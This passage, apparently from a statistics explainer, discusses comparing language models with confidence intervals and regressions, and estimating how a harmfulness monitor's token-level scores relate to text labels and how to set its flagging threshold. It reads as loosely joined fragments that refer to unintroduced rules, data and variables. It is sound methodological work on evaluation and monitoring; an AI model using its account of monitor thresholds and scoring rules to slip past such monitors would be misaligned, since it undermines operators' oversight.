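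Their rule treats two language models as equivalent when the narrower of the two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model tested on only five questions would have a very wide interval, so it could count as equivalent to almost any other model. A safer rule is to set the largest difference between the models that would not matter, then check whether the interval for that difference stays within this limit.

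More elaborate regressions are easier to get wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six language models in one regression and finds that this can change which ranking claims are credible, but only with the right random effects. The paper gives its own first attempt as an example of getting this wrong. *DEPART* (2026) reports that standard software often fails to reach a solution when many combinations of model, test and language have only one result.

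### What the data must contain

To estimate the within slope, a researcher needs labels for single tokens or passages. Copying each text's label to all of its tokens does not help, because every token's x then equals its text's average, so x - x̄ⱼ is always zero and b cannot be estimated. Labelling the tokens in a random sample of texts is enough to estimate both slopes, provided the sample includes enough harmful texts.

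Separating an interaction from noise requires repeated measurements, but in Wang's data each language model attempted each puzzle only once. The within-puzzle slope for models therefore compares different models on the same puzzle, and cannot show whether any one model takes longer when it fails.

The between slope also describes only the mean. It would show that the mean ranks P above Q, but not whether the maximum or a moving average does better. To test those rules, the operator has to calculate each text's score under each rule and relate it to the text's label and length, with one observation per text.

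Even with a perfectly estimated regression, the operator still has to choose a threshold and decide between a monitor that misses attacks and one that flags ordinary customers. That decision depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept to catch one more attack, as did the choice between the mean and the moving average in Google DeepMind's tests. More data would make the estimates of both error rates more precise, but it would not settle that tradeoff.
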